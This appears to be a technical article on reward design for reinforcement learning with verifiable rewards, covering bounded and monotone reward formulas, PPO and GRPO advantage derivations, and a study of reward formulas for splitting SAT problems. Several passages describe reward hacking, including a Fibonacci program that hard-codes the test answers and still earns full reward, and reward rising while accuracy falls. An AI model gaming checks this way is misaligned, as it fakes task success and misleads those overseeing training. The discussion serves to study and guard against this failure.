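# Bounded and monotone reward functions in reinforcement learning from verifiable outcomes

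## From a checked result to a policy update

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a number called the reward records how well the action turned out, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. When the system is a language model, its actions are tokens, the short fragments of text that make up its answer. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by running the model's code against tests or comparing the model's number with the known one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, named this practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as a dominant way of improving a model's reasoning.

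A designer has more to decide when a check returns a measurement, such as a running time, than when it returns pass or fail, because the designer must choose a formula that converts the measurement into a reward. Designers often want this formula to be bounded, so that the reward stays between two fixed numbers for every task and output, and monotone, so that the reward never falls when the measured result improves. Whether either property has the intended effect depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

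### One prompt, eight programs

A coding prompt in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* asks for a Python function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, starting from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. The language model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs, from which we sample eight programs. A checker tests whether each program returns 0 for fib(0), 1 for fib(1) and 55 for fib(10). Suppose two programs pass all three tests and six fail at least one. Under the simplest rule, the two that pass earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0.

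*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) rewards a program by the fraction of hidden tests it passes, so the reward is graded but stays between 0 and 1. Together AI trained an agent to repair software and gave it a reward of 1 only if the repair passed a selection of tests within five minutes, so running time mattered only as a threshold. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open reasoning model, added a reward for correct formatting to the reward for accuracy, weighting the two equally. Its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them open to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through a flaw in the measurement rather than by doing the task.

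Training algorithms work with the return, the sum of rewards from a given point onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus all the tokens so far as the state. The only reward for a Fibonacci program comes at the end. Language model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, as Lambert notes, so the return at every token is the final score.

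The update depends on each output's advantage, which is its return minus the expected return. If the expected return is taken to be the average of the eight programs, it is 0.25. The two programs that passed then have an advantage of 0.75, and the six that failed have an advantage of -0.25.

### The basic policy gradient

The update follows this direction:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

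Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the state before it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives that token in that state. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled outputs. The algorithm multiplies $g$ by a small learning rate and adds the result to the weights. This update makes a program's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

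The reward enters this formula only through $A_t$, which acts as a multiplier, so doubling an output's advantage doubles its contribution to the weight update. This is why the size of a reward can matter, as well as its sign or rank.

Lambert gives the standard result that subtracting a baseline, such as the expected return, from the return leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline depends only on the state, and that a good baseline makes the gradient less noisy. If the checker had given 101 for a pass and 100 for a failure, an update without a baseline would have pushed up the probabilities of all eight programs almost equally, and sampling noise would have hidden the difference between passes and failures.

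### PPO and its critic

Sampling is expensive, so engineers like to take several steps on each batch of outputs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the basic gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, PPO, maximises a clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

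The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights $\theta$, $p_t^{\text{new}}$, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the batch, $p_t^{\text{old}}$. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a passing program had probability 0.50 at sampling time, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.60. If the program failed, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.40. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction is still penalized in full.

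On seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each, Schulman and colleagues scored the objective without clipping at −0.39 and the version with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ at 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The negative score was due to one task, where training without clipping ended up far worse than acting at random. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further, but it does not hold the ratio in place (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026), and it does not change $A_t$.

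PPO normally takes its expectation from a critic, a second network that outputs a predicted return $V(s_t)$ for each state $s_t$. In the simplest version, the advantage is $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, and the critic learns by reducing the squared error $(V(s_t) - G_t)^2$. If the critic predicts 0.6 once a program has its base cases right, a pass gives the next token an advantage of 0.4 and a failure gives it −0.6. Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, a refinement that blends the critic's predictions at several later positions. The critic's quality seems to matter in practice, since *Tulu 3* got its best scores on school mathematics by starting the critic from a trained reward model rather than from the policy.

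### GRPO

A critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to predict a value at every token although the reward arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave these two reasons for dropping it. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

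Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the mean. Every token in output $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and adds a separate penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy differs from a frozen reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs.

In the Fibonacci group the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each passing program gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the general case. With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate $p$, a correct output gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the advantages depend only on the pass rate. A lone success among eight gets 2.65, and a lone success among 64 gets 7.94. If all the programs pass,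 or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero in that case.

Dividing by the standard deviation is contested because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every output is right or nearly every one is wrong. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Lambert cautions that this weakens the signal from hard prompts with only one or two successes, which may be the most worth learning from.

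### Bounded, monotone and saturating functions

A reward is strictly monotone if it rises whenever the measured quality rises; a plain monotone reward may also stay level. A saturating reward is monotone and flattens as it nears its upper limit. The table applies seven reward formulas to correct programs that replace a baseline taking $t_0 = 10$ seconds. A new program that takes $t$ seconds has a speedup of $t_0/t$.

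| Reward for a correct program | $t$ = 5 | $t$ = 1 | $t$ = 0.01 | Bounded? | Monotone in speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1: 1 if correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes, not strictly |
| Linear: $-t$ | −5 | −1 | −0.01 | no | strictly |
| Ratio: $t_0/t$ | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | no | strictly |
| Logarithm: $\ln(t_0/t)$ | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 | no | strictly |
| Clipped logarithm: the same, held between −2 and 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes, not strictly |
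| Sigmoid of the logarithm: $t_0/(t_0+t)$ | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.999 | yes | strictly |
| $1/(1+t)$ | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.99 | yes | strictly |

The logarithm shrinks large speedups but does not bound the reward. A speedup of 1,000 becomes 6.91, and every further factor of ten adds another 2.30. The value also falls without limit as the speedup approaches zero. Only the clip in the next row bounds it. In practice, a time limit stops the slowest programs and the clock cannot resolve the fastest, so even the plain ratio has a largest possible value. But that value depends on the clock and the baseline, and may run to millions.

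The last two rows belong to the same family, since the sigmoid row becomes $1/(1+t)$ when the baseline takes exactly one second. The "1" therefore implicitly depends on the unit of time. Timing the same three programs in milliseconds gives rewards of about 0.0002, 0.001 and 0.09. The reward is still bounded and strictly monotone, but it now barely separates the first two programs. Saturation also depends on the variable the reward is plotted against. $1/(1+t)$ flattens towards 1 as speedup grows, but as a function of time it is steepest at zero, so saving a fixed amount of time raises the reward most when it brings the runtime to zero.

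### Why pass or fail is the easy case

None of this arises with a 0/1 reward, because the square, exponential or sigmoid of a two-valued score also has only two values. The designer can choose only how far apart they are. GRPO removes the effect of that choice, since raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 10 multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by ten and leaves every advantage unchanged. *Tulu 3* used PPO with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its developers chose 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further. They also normalised advantages across the batch, so the constant could still affect mainly the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

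The scale of rewards matters again when outcomes are graded. A recursive Fibonacci program and one that uses a loop can both pass the tests, but computing fib(40) takes about 331 million function calls with the recursive version and about forty additions with the loop. A designer who prefers the loop must decide how much more reward to give it, and whether a hundredfold gain on this task should outweigh a twofold gain on a harder one. Group normalisation cannot settle this because it removes only a common shift and a common scale. The relative gaps between outputs remain, and a single extreme reward can dominate the group.

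Other measurements besides running time can also vary widely. The length of an answer may range from a few tokens to tens of thousands, and a logic solver's effort, counted in search steps, may vary even more. A stated probability lies between 0 and 1, but the score computed from it may not. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a term for honest confidence to a correctness reward. They proved that the Brier score, a squared error that never exceeds 1, preserves the incentive to give the answer most likely to be right. This guarantee fails for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

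*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) avoids most of the problem on tasks that have a score but no known best answer by ranking the sampled solutions and basing the reward on rank. The size of the gaps between scores then no longer affects the reward, even when a designer might want it to.

### Instability and exploitability

Designers who ask for bounded rewards are usually worried about either instability or exploitability. Instability means that updates become too large or too noisy, and the policy loses abilities it had. The extreme case is collapse, a lasting fall in task performance during training. The unclipped robot that ended up worse than random is an example, and its failure can be explained without supposing that it found a loophole. Exploitability means that the policy improves only on the proxy reward, the training score that stands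 in for the quality the designer wants.

The two failures look different on a chart. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's record of failed training runs on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) lists them as separate symptoms with separate first checks. Verma recommends checking the policy's randomness, the spread of rewards and the length of outputs when the randomness collapses and then explodes, and inspecting the components of the reward when the reward rises while test results fall. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so training would have seemed to be progressing steadily to anyone monitoring only the reward.

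A bound limits the size of the reward, so it addresses instability most directly. Its effect on exploitation is much less certain. A program that stores the answers for 0, 1 and 10 and computes nothing passes all three Fibonacci tests and receives the full reward of 1, as does a program that computes the sequence. If there is also a bonus for speed, the program with stored answers may well be the fastest in the group, and any strictly monotone formula will then rank it first. A bound limits only how much more reward it receives than the others. *Tulu 3* reported over-optimisation with a reward that could only be 10 or 0 for a finished answer. As its developers weakened the penalty for drifting, average scores across their benchmarks typically fell. Forgetting may explain some of that fall, but they also documented over-optimised answers to prompts with checkable constraints.

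A flawed check can accept incorrect answers, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the only failure mode of verifiable rewards, but it can also disrupt the learning itself. Agentica and Together AI, training a model on programming problems, found that several popular datasets contained problems with wrong or missing tests. They blamed the resulting empty or misleading rewards for destabilising training. To fix this, they kept only the problems whose official solutions passed every test, without changing the reward formula.

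## Design reasoning: four reward formulas for splitting SAT problems

A logic solver reports several counts about a single attempt, and a designer who wants one reward has to combine them. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) considered four formulas for doing this while training a small language model to help such a solver. They chose one because it is bounded and monotone, and gave a reason for rejecting each of the others. They supported their choice with proofs and argument, but ran no experiment comparing the formulas.

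### Splitting a formula in two

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one entry in every clause must hold. Mijnders, de Wilde and Heule (2014), in *Symbiosis of Search and Heuristics for Random 3-SAT*, work through an example with these five clauses, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

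$$(x_3 \lor \neg x_1) \land (x_3 \lor x_2 \lor x_1) \land (x_4 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_1) \land (\neg x_4 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_1) \land (x_4 \lor \neg x_3 \lor x_2)$$

Setting $x_1$ to true satisfies the second, third and fourth clauses. The first clause can then hold only if $x_3$ is true, and this kind of forced assignment is called a unit propagation. It satisfies the first clause and leaves only $x_2 \lor x_4$. Setting $x_1$ to true therefore produces one unit propagation ($u = 1$) and eliminates four clauses ($e = 4$). Setting $x_1$ to false eliminates one clause and forces nothing, so $u = 0$ and $e = 1$.

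From there a solver has to guess, and each guess is called a decision. A guess that leads to a contradiction produces a conflict, from which the solver learns a new clause that rules out the same mistake. Suppose the solver always takes the lowest-numbered free variable and tries true first. With $x_1$ true, the solver finishes after one decision ($d = 1$, $c = 0$). With $x_1$ false, setting $x_2$ to true forces $x_4$ to be both true and false. The solver learns that $x_2$ must be false, and propagation determines the remaining variables ($d = 1$, $c = 1$).

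Some formulas are too hard for one solver. *Cube and Conquer*, by Heule, Kullmann and colleagues, proposed splitting a formula into thousands or millions of subproblems and solving each one. A cube is the set of assignments that defines a subproblem. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used the method in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* to prove that the natural numbers cannot be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The computation took about two days on 800 cores.

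How well splitting works depends heavily on the choice of variables. The aim is to create subproblems of roughly equal difficulty, because a few very hard ones can delay the whole computation (*From the Finite to the Infinite*, 2025). Erata and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, to read a formula as text and name the next variable to split on. Because the model's context was limited, they used only formulas with at most 600 variables and 1,000 clauses.

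### The four formulas

The counts $u$ and $e$ measure how much an assignment immediately simplifies the SAT formula. The counts $d$ and $c$ come from running a solver on the simplified formula for up to one second, and they approximate the remaining difficulty. The table gives each reward formula's value in three cases, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the positive constant $\varepsilon$ close to zero. The time-based reward formula uses only the solving time $t$, so the counts do not determine its value.

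| Reward | Formula | $u+e=100$, $d+c=0$ | $u+e=1$, $d+c=0$ | $u+e=10$, $d+c=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $\alpha(u+e) - \beta(d+c)$ | 100 | 1 | −990 |
| Multiplicative | $\dfrac{u+e+1}{d+c+1}$ | 101 | 2 | 0.011 |
| Time-based | $\dfrac{1}{1+t}$ | – | – | – |
| Log ratio (chosen) | $\dfrac{\log(1+\varepsilon+u+e)}{\log(1+\varepsilon+u+e+d+c)}$ | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

Erata and colleagues rejected the additive formula because it is unbounded and can produce huge negative rewards, which they say destabilise training. They rejected the multiplicative formula because it can grow without limit when the solver needs no decisions. They objected to the time-based formula because the system, caching and parallel solvers that behave differently from run to run all add noise.

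In the cases shown in the first two columns of values, the solver finishes without making a decision or meeting a conflict, so no search remains. The additive formula still gives the first case a reward a hundred times as high as the second, and the multiplicative formula about fifty times as high. The log ratio gives both a reward of 1. It is therefore not strictly monotone there, but the tie is easy to defend, since a solved subproblem needs no further work, however many clauses the split eliminated.

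As with speedups, the two unbounded formulas have limits in practice, though these are very wide. With at most 600 variables and 1,000 clauses, $u+e$ cannot exceed 1,600, so the multiplicative reward cannot exceed 1,601. The one-second limit also restricts $d+c$. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, report averages for the solver Glucose that imply roughly 35,000 to 51,000 decisions a second on the easiest test problems of each type. Adding conflicts might bring the total to 100,000, which would put the additive reward near −100,000.

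### What the proofs establish

With $N = 1+\varepsilon+u+e$ and $D = N+d+c$, the log ratio is $R = \log N / \log D$. No count can be negative, so $D \ge N > 1$. Both logarithms are therefore positive and $\log N \le \log D$, so $0 < R \le 1$. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division of zero by zero when all four counts are zero.

For monotonicity, a rise in $d$ or $c$ increases only the denominator, so $R$ falls. A rise in $u$ or $e$ increases both parts of the fraction, and the proof needs a derivative:

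$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial u} = \frac{D\log D - N\log N}{N\,D\,\log^2 D}$$

Since $x \log x$ grows with $x$ above 1, and $D \ge N$, this is never negative. It is zero exactly when $D = N$, that is, when $d + c = 0$, so the log ratio gives the first two cases in the table the same value.

The last proposition gives the limits of $R$, which equals 1 when $d = c = 0$ and approaches 0 as $d + c$ grows without bound. The second limit is correct, but $R$ nears it only when $d + c$ is very large. With $u+e = 10$, the reward drops to 0.1 only when $D$ reaches $11^{10}$, about 26 billion. At 100,000 decisions and conflicts it is still 0.21, and with $u+e = 100$ it is 0.40. Very low rewards therefore go only to assignments that simplify almost nothing.

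These proofs show that the log ratio has the desired properties, but not that a designer who wants those properties should choose it. Replacing the multiplicative reward $r$ with $r/(1+r)$ gives the three cases scores of 0.99, 0.67 and 0.011. This version is bounded and strictly monotone, and it ranks all assignments exactly as the multiplicative formula does.

The log ratio ranks some of them differently. Suppose one assignment gives $u+e = 100$ and $d+c = 1000$, and another gives $u+e = 1$ and $d+c = 10$. The multiplicative formula scores the second higher, 0.18 to 0.10. The log ratio scores the first higher, 0.66 to 0.28, although the solver did a hundred times as much work on it. Monotonicity doesn't determine which ranking is right, because neither assignment is better on both measures.

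Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-ACT*, avoid that choice. They train a network to pick a solver's decisions by comparing trial runs that start from the same state. One action beats another if only its run finishes, if its run takes no more search steps of any kind and fewer of at least one kind, or if its run reaches the final result more directly. When these criteria conflict, or none applies, the pair stays unordered and the network learns nothing from it. Sun and colleagues treat more propagations as worse because they measure them during the search, whereas Erata and colleagues count the propagations that follow directly from a split and treat more as better. A proof of monotonicity assumes the designer's view of which direction is better.

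### Noise and the rejected formulas

Erata and colleagues rejected the time-based formula even though it is bounded and monotone, so their choice depended partly on a third requirement, that the measurement be repeatable. Tönshoff and Grohe offer some support for this requirement. They trained a graph neural network to guide SAT solvers and found training less stable when it aimed to reduce processor time instead of the number of decisions. Timing noise is also a problem for rewards in program optimisation.

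Counting steps removes only part of the variation. Solvers make arbitrary choices that depend on a random seed, and *North-East Lattice Paths Avoiding k Collinear Points via Satisfiability* (2025) reports the median of 15 runs with different seeds because solving times on one formula vary so widely. A new seed changes the number of decisions and conflicts as well as the time. The one-second limit also makes $d$ and $c$ depend on the machine's speed when a trial run ends unsolved. A busy machine completes fewer steps before the limit, so the assignment earns a higher reward.

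The logarithm also helps by reducing the effect of a slowdown on the reward, which has little to do with the bound. With $u+e = 100$, a slowdown that halves the recorded steps from 100,000 to 50,000 raises the log ratio only from 0.40 to 0.43, while the additive reward would rise by 50,000.

The claim that the additive formula destabilises training is harder to accept as a general rule. Tönshoff and Grohe trained successfully with GRPO using a reward that has no lower bound, the negative of the number of decisions. On their largest random problems, the trained network cut Glucose's mean running time by 69% when a solution existed and by 41% when none did. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes differences in scale between problems. Tönshoff and Grohe also trained on problems that the solver could finish in a fraction of a second, which probably limited the spread of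 the rewards.

### Scale in the tree search

Erata and colleagues first used their reward to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, and never used it in a policy gradient. This kind of search explores a tree of possible choices and spends more effort on branches that have done well. Each node is a formula, and each of its children is that formula after one variable is assigned a value. At each node, the search considers both values of up to six variables. Five existing heuristics propose the variables, and random picks fill any remaining places. The search then runs the solver on a selected child and passes the reward back up the path to the root.

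To select a child $a$, the search uses a rule called UCT, which Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, write as the largest value of

$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N_a}}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the child's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of visits to the parent, and $N_a$ is the number of visits to the child. The second term is a bonus for children the search has rarely tried. Erata and colleagues fixed $C$ at 2, so the size of the reward determines how much that bonus counts.

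If two children have average rewards that hold steady at 0.8 and 0.6, the rule visits them about 810 and 190 times over 1,000 visits. If they instead have the multiplicative rewards 101 and 2 from the table, the weaker child's bonus never exceeds 5.3 after its first visit. That is too small to make up the difference of 99, so the stronger child gets the other 999 visits. Schmöcker and colleagues describe how a constant far below the scale of the rewards makes the search greedy, while one far above it makes the search pick almost uniformly. The original analysis of UCT assumed total rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward between $a$ and $b$ needs a constant $b - a$ times as large to keep the same guarantees.

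This is the best argument for a bound in Erata and colleagues' project, and it does not depend on claims about unstable training. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) identifies the same problem in automated planning, where earlier tree searches fed raw heuristic values into a rule that assumes a known, bounded range. A bound is only one solution. Schmöcker and colleagues got their best results by setting the constant to twice the standard deviation of the value estimates in the tree, so it adjusts to any scale.

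A bounded reward does not guarantee a bounded return. In their formal model, Erata and colleagues define the value of a formula as the reward for the best split plus the average value of the two formulas it produces, with no discounting. Averaging prevents the two branches from adding up, but rewards still accumulate with depth. The value therefore doesn't always stay on the same scale as the reward, as they write that it does. A split that solves both halves at once is worth 1, while three successive levels of mediocre splits at 0.5 each are worth 1.5, so maximising this value could favour prolonged splitting. The actual search avoids the problem because it averages the rewards passed up to each node.

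### From rewards to preference pairs

After the search, each candidate variable has two rewards, one for each value it can take. Erata and colleagues combine them into a score:

$$\text{score} = R_{\text{true}} \times R_{\text{false}} + R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{false}}$$

In the small example, splitting on $x_1$ gives rewards of 0.92 and 0.50 and a score of 1.88. Under the same guessing rule, splitting on $x_2$ gives a reward of 0.79 on both sides and a score of 2.21, so the balanced split ranks higher. Mijnders and colleagues also select $x_2$, by counting how many clauses each assignment shortens to two entries.

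Erata and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sum of the two rewards, the score is highest when they are equal. An uneven pair with a larger sum can still score higher. The March solver uses the same product-plus-sum formula, and Jha, Li and colleagues (2024) adopted it for their own splitting tool in *AlphaMapleSAT*. Both apply it to propagation measurements that can be much larger than 1, where the product dominates the score. Mijnders and colleagues describe the product as the usual way to get a small, balanced tree, and the sum as a way to break ties.

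When rewards are at most 1, the sum outweighs the product instead, because the product can never exceed half the sum. A split with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 1.47, beating a split with 0.55 on each side, which scores 1.40. If all four rewards are multiplied by 100, the balanced split wins by 3,135 to 2,820. By bounding the reward, Erata and colleagues weakened the preference for balance that the formula has in March.

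Once the scores exist, only their order counts. At each node the highest-scoring variable becomes the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes an explanation for each without knowing which is which. The model then trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

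$x$ is the formula, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $\tau$ a constant. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the frozen copy. The loss doesn't include the scores, so a pair that scored 2.9 and 0.5 has the same weight as a pair that scored 1.41 and 1.40, and a reward of −100,000 could not produce an oversized update.

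### The solving results

Erata and colleagues tested the model on 100 formulas from SAT competitions, half of them satisfiable, allowing 30 minutes for each and doing five runs in all. Before DPO, they used supervised learning to fine-tune the model on 4,332 splitting decisions made by GPT-OSS-120B. They recorded every valid decision, whether or not it led to a solution, so the reward did not affect this stage.

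| Splitting method | Mean solved per run | Solved in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.8 | 46 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO only | 41.8 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning only | 46.0 | 51 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning then DPO | 47.4 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.8 | 50 |
| Random variable | 45.6 | 52 |
| Best conventional heuristic over five runs (z3_unit) | 51.6 | 53 |
| AlphaMapleSAT | 56.0 | 56 |

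The fully trained model matches the best conventional heuristic over five attempts but trails it on a single attempt. Random splitting comes within one formula of both over five attempts, so trying different splits seems to account for much of the improvement from repeated runs.

The reward formula could have affected only the two rows that involve DPO. Adding DPO to fine-tuning raised the mean by 1.4 SAT formulas and the five-run total by two. Erata and colleagues consider this gain too small to be certain of with 100 SAT formulas and one trained model. Applying DPO to the untrained model lowered the mean by one. Even a large gain would show only that these preference pairs were useful. Testing whether the log ratio was responsible would require also training on pairs built with the other reward formulas. The reward formulas may often agree on the best and worst of six candidates, in which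 case the choice between them would hardly matter.

AlphaMapleSAT had the best results with a reward based on propagations alone, which has no fixed upper limit. This is not evidence against the log ratio, because AlphaMapleSAT runs a new search on every formula it solves, while the trained model answers without searching. Erata and colleagues suggest putting their reward into AlphaMapleSAT, which would allow a direct comparison of the two rewards under the same search, but they do not report doing so.

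## Derivations: what large rewards do inside PPO and GRPO

The training method that Erata and colleagues chose uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO and GRPO use the numerical values. Suppose a designer rewards speed, most of the model's programs run between 1.0 and 1.6 times as fast as the baseline, and a timer fault records one at 50 times. That reading can make a PPO update far too large, a problem GRPO avoids, but in GRPO it can still hide nearly all the differences between the other programs.

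### Large and rare rewards

Because the basic policy gradient is linear in the reward, multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the update's mean by 10 and its variance by 100. This does no harm in itself, because dividing the learning rate by 10 undoes both.

No learning rate can fix the noise from rewards that are both large and rare. If one output in a thousand earns 1,000 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 1, the same as if every output earned 1. But the noise in the update depends on the average squared reward, which is 1,000 instead of 1. With batches of 100 outputs, about nine batches in ten contain no large reward and provide no learning signal. In the tenth, a single output determines almost the whole update. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline hardly helps, because it only reduces the large reward from 1,000 to 999.

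### The critic and the clipped ratio

Large returns affect PPO's critic first, through its squared error. If the critic predicts 1.3 for the speed task, the squared error is about 2,370 for the faulty reading and 0.09 for an honest program at 1.6. The critic's gradient is proportional to the error before squaring, so the faulty program produces a gradient about 160 times as large as the honest one does. Where the critic and the policy share layers, that gradient also disturbs the policy directly.

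If the policy and critic are separate networks, the large reward harms the policy one step later. Suppose the update moves the critic's prediction a tenth of the way towards 50, to about 6.2. The next honest program then gets an advantage of about −4.6 if its speedup is 1.6 and −5.2 if it is 1.0. The policy update makes either program less likely, although the faster one is among the best the model can write. The effect of the critic's error cancels over many samples, as it does for any baseline that depends only on the state, but in a finite batch it adds noise much larger than the difference between the two programs' rewards.

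PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it restricts the probability ratio and not the advantage. At the first step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, which is inside the permitted range, so the gradient is the full advantage times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. An advantage of 48.7 therefore produces a gradient about 160 times as large as an advantage of 0.3 would.

Clipping also applies at only one of the ratio's two limits, depending on the sign of the advantage. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) lists the cases for GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses one ratio for a whole output, and the same rule holds in PPO. If the advantage is negative and the ratio is above its upper limit, clipping does not remove the gradient, which grows with the ratio. A critic whose value estimates are too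 high makes many advantages negative, so more outputs fall into this case.

### What whitening, gradient clipping and Adam remove

Most PPO code rescales the update in more than one way, and all of these methods remove a constant factor better than they remove a single outlier. Advantage whitening subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying every advantage by 10 changes nothing. If a batch has 512 advantages, half at 0.5 and half at −0.5, whitening turns them into 1 and −1. If one of them is 50 instead, it becomes 22, and the others shrink to about 0.2 in magnitude. Whitening acts only on the advantages, so the critic still trains on the raw return of 50.

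Gradient-norm clipping shortens any batch gradient that exceeds a maximum length and keeps its direction. When every gradient exceeds the maximum, a constant factor multiplying them all has no effect after clipping. If one output with a faulty reward reading contributes a gradient of length 50 and the correctly scored outputs together contribute 0.5, clipping to length 1 reduces the latter contribution to about 0.01. The step is no longer dangerously large, but its direction still comes almost entirely from the faulty reading.

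The Adam optimiser divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the step unchanged. Suppose a weight's gradient normally has size 1 and a random sign, and one batch produces a gradient of 100. With Adam's usual decay constants, 0.9 and 0.999, that step is about 3 learning rates long, against roughly 0.2 for an ordinary one, and momentum carries the weight about 30 learning rates in total. The spike also raises the squared average, which makes ordinary steps 3.3 times shorter at first and still 1.4 times shorter after 2,300 further steps.

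This problem arose in game-playing agents long before it did in language models. DQN, which DeepMind trained on 49 Atari games in 2015, had to use the same settings for games whose scores differed enormously. Its developers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. This kept the critic's errors on a similar scale, but it discarded the size of each reward and so changed the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but after clipping they were worth the same. In 2016, DeepMind researchers introduced Pop-Art, which controls the critic's errors without bounding the reward. It tracks the mean and scale of the critic's targets, normalises them, and adjusts the critic's last layer so that its existing predictions do not change. Pop-Art let an agent learn from the raw scores, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned to chase ghosts.

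### One faulty reading in a GRPO group

GRPO has no critic that large rewards could disrupt, and its normalisation produces the same advantages if every reward $r$ in a group is replaced with $ar + b$, using the same $b$ and the same positive $a$ throughout the group.

The normalisation also bounds each advantage. In a group of $G$ outputs the advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to $G$. If one output has advantage $x$, the other $G-1$ must add up to $-x$, and their squares add up to at least $x^2/(G-1)$, the value they reach when all are equal. Therefore

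$$x^2 + \frac{x^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |x| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

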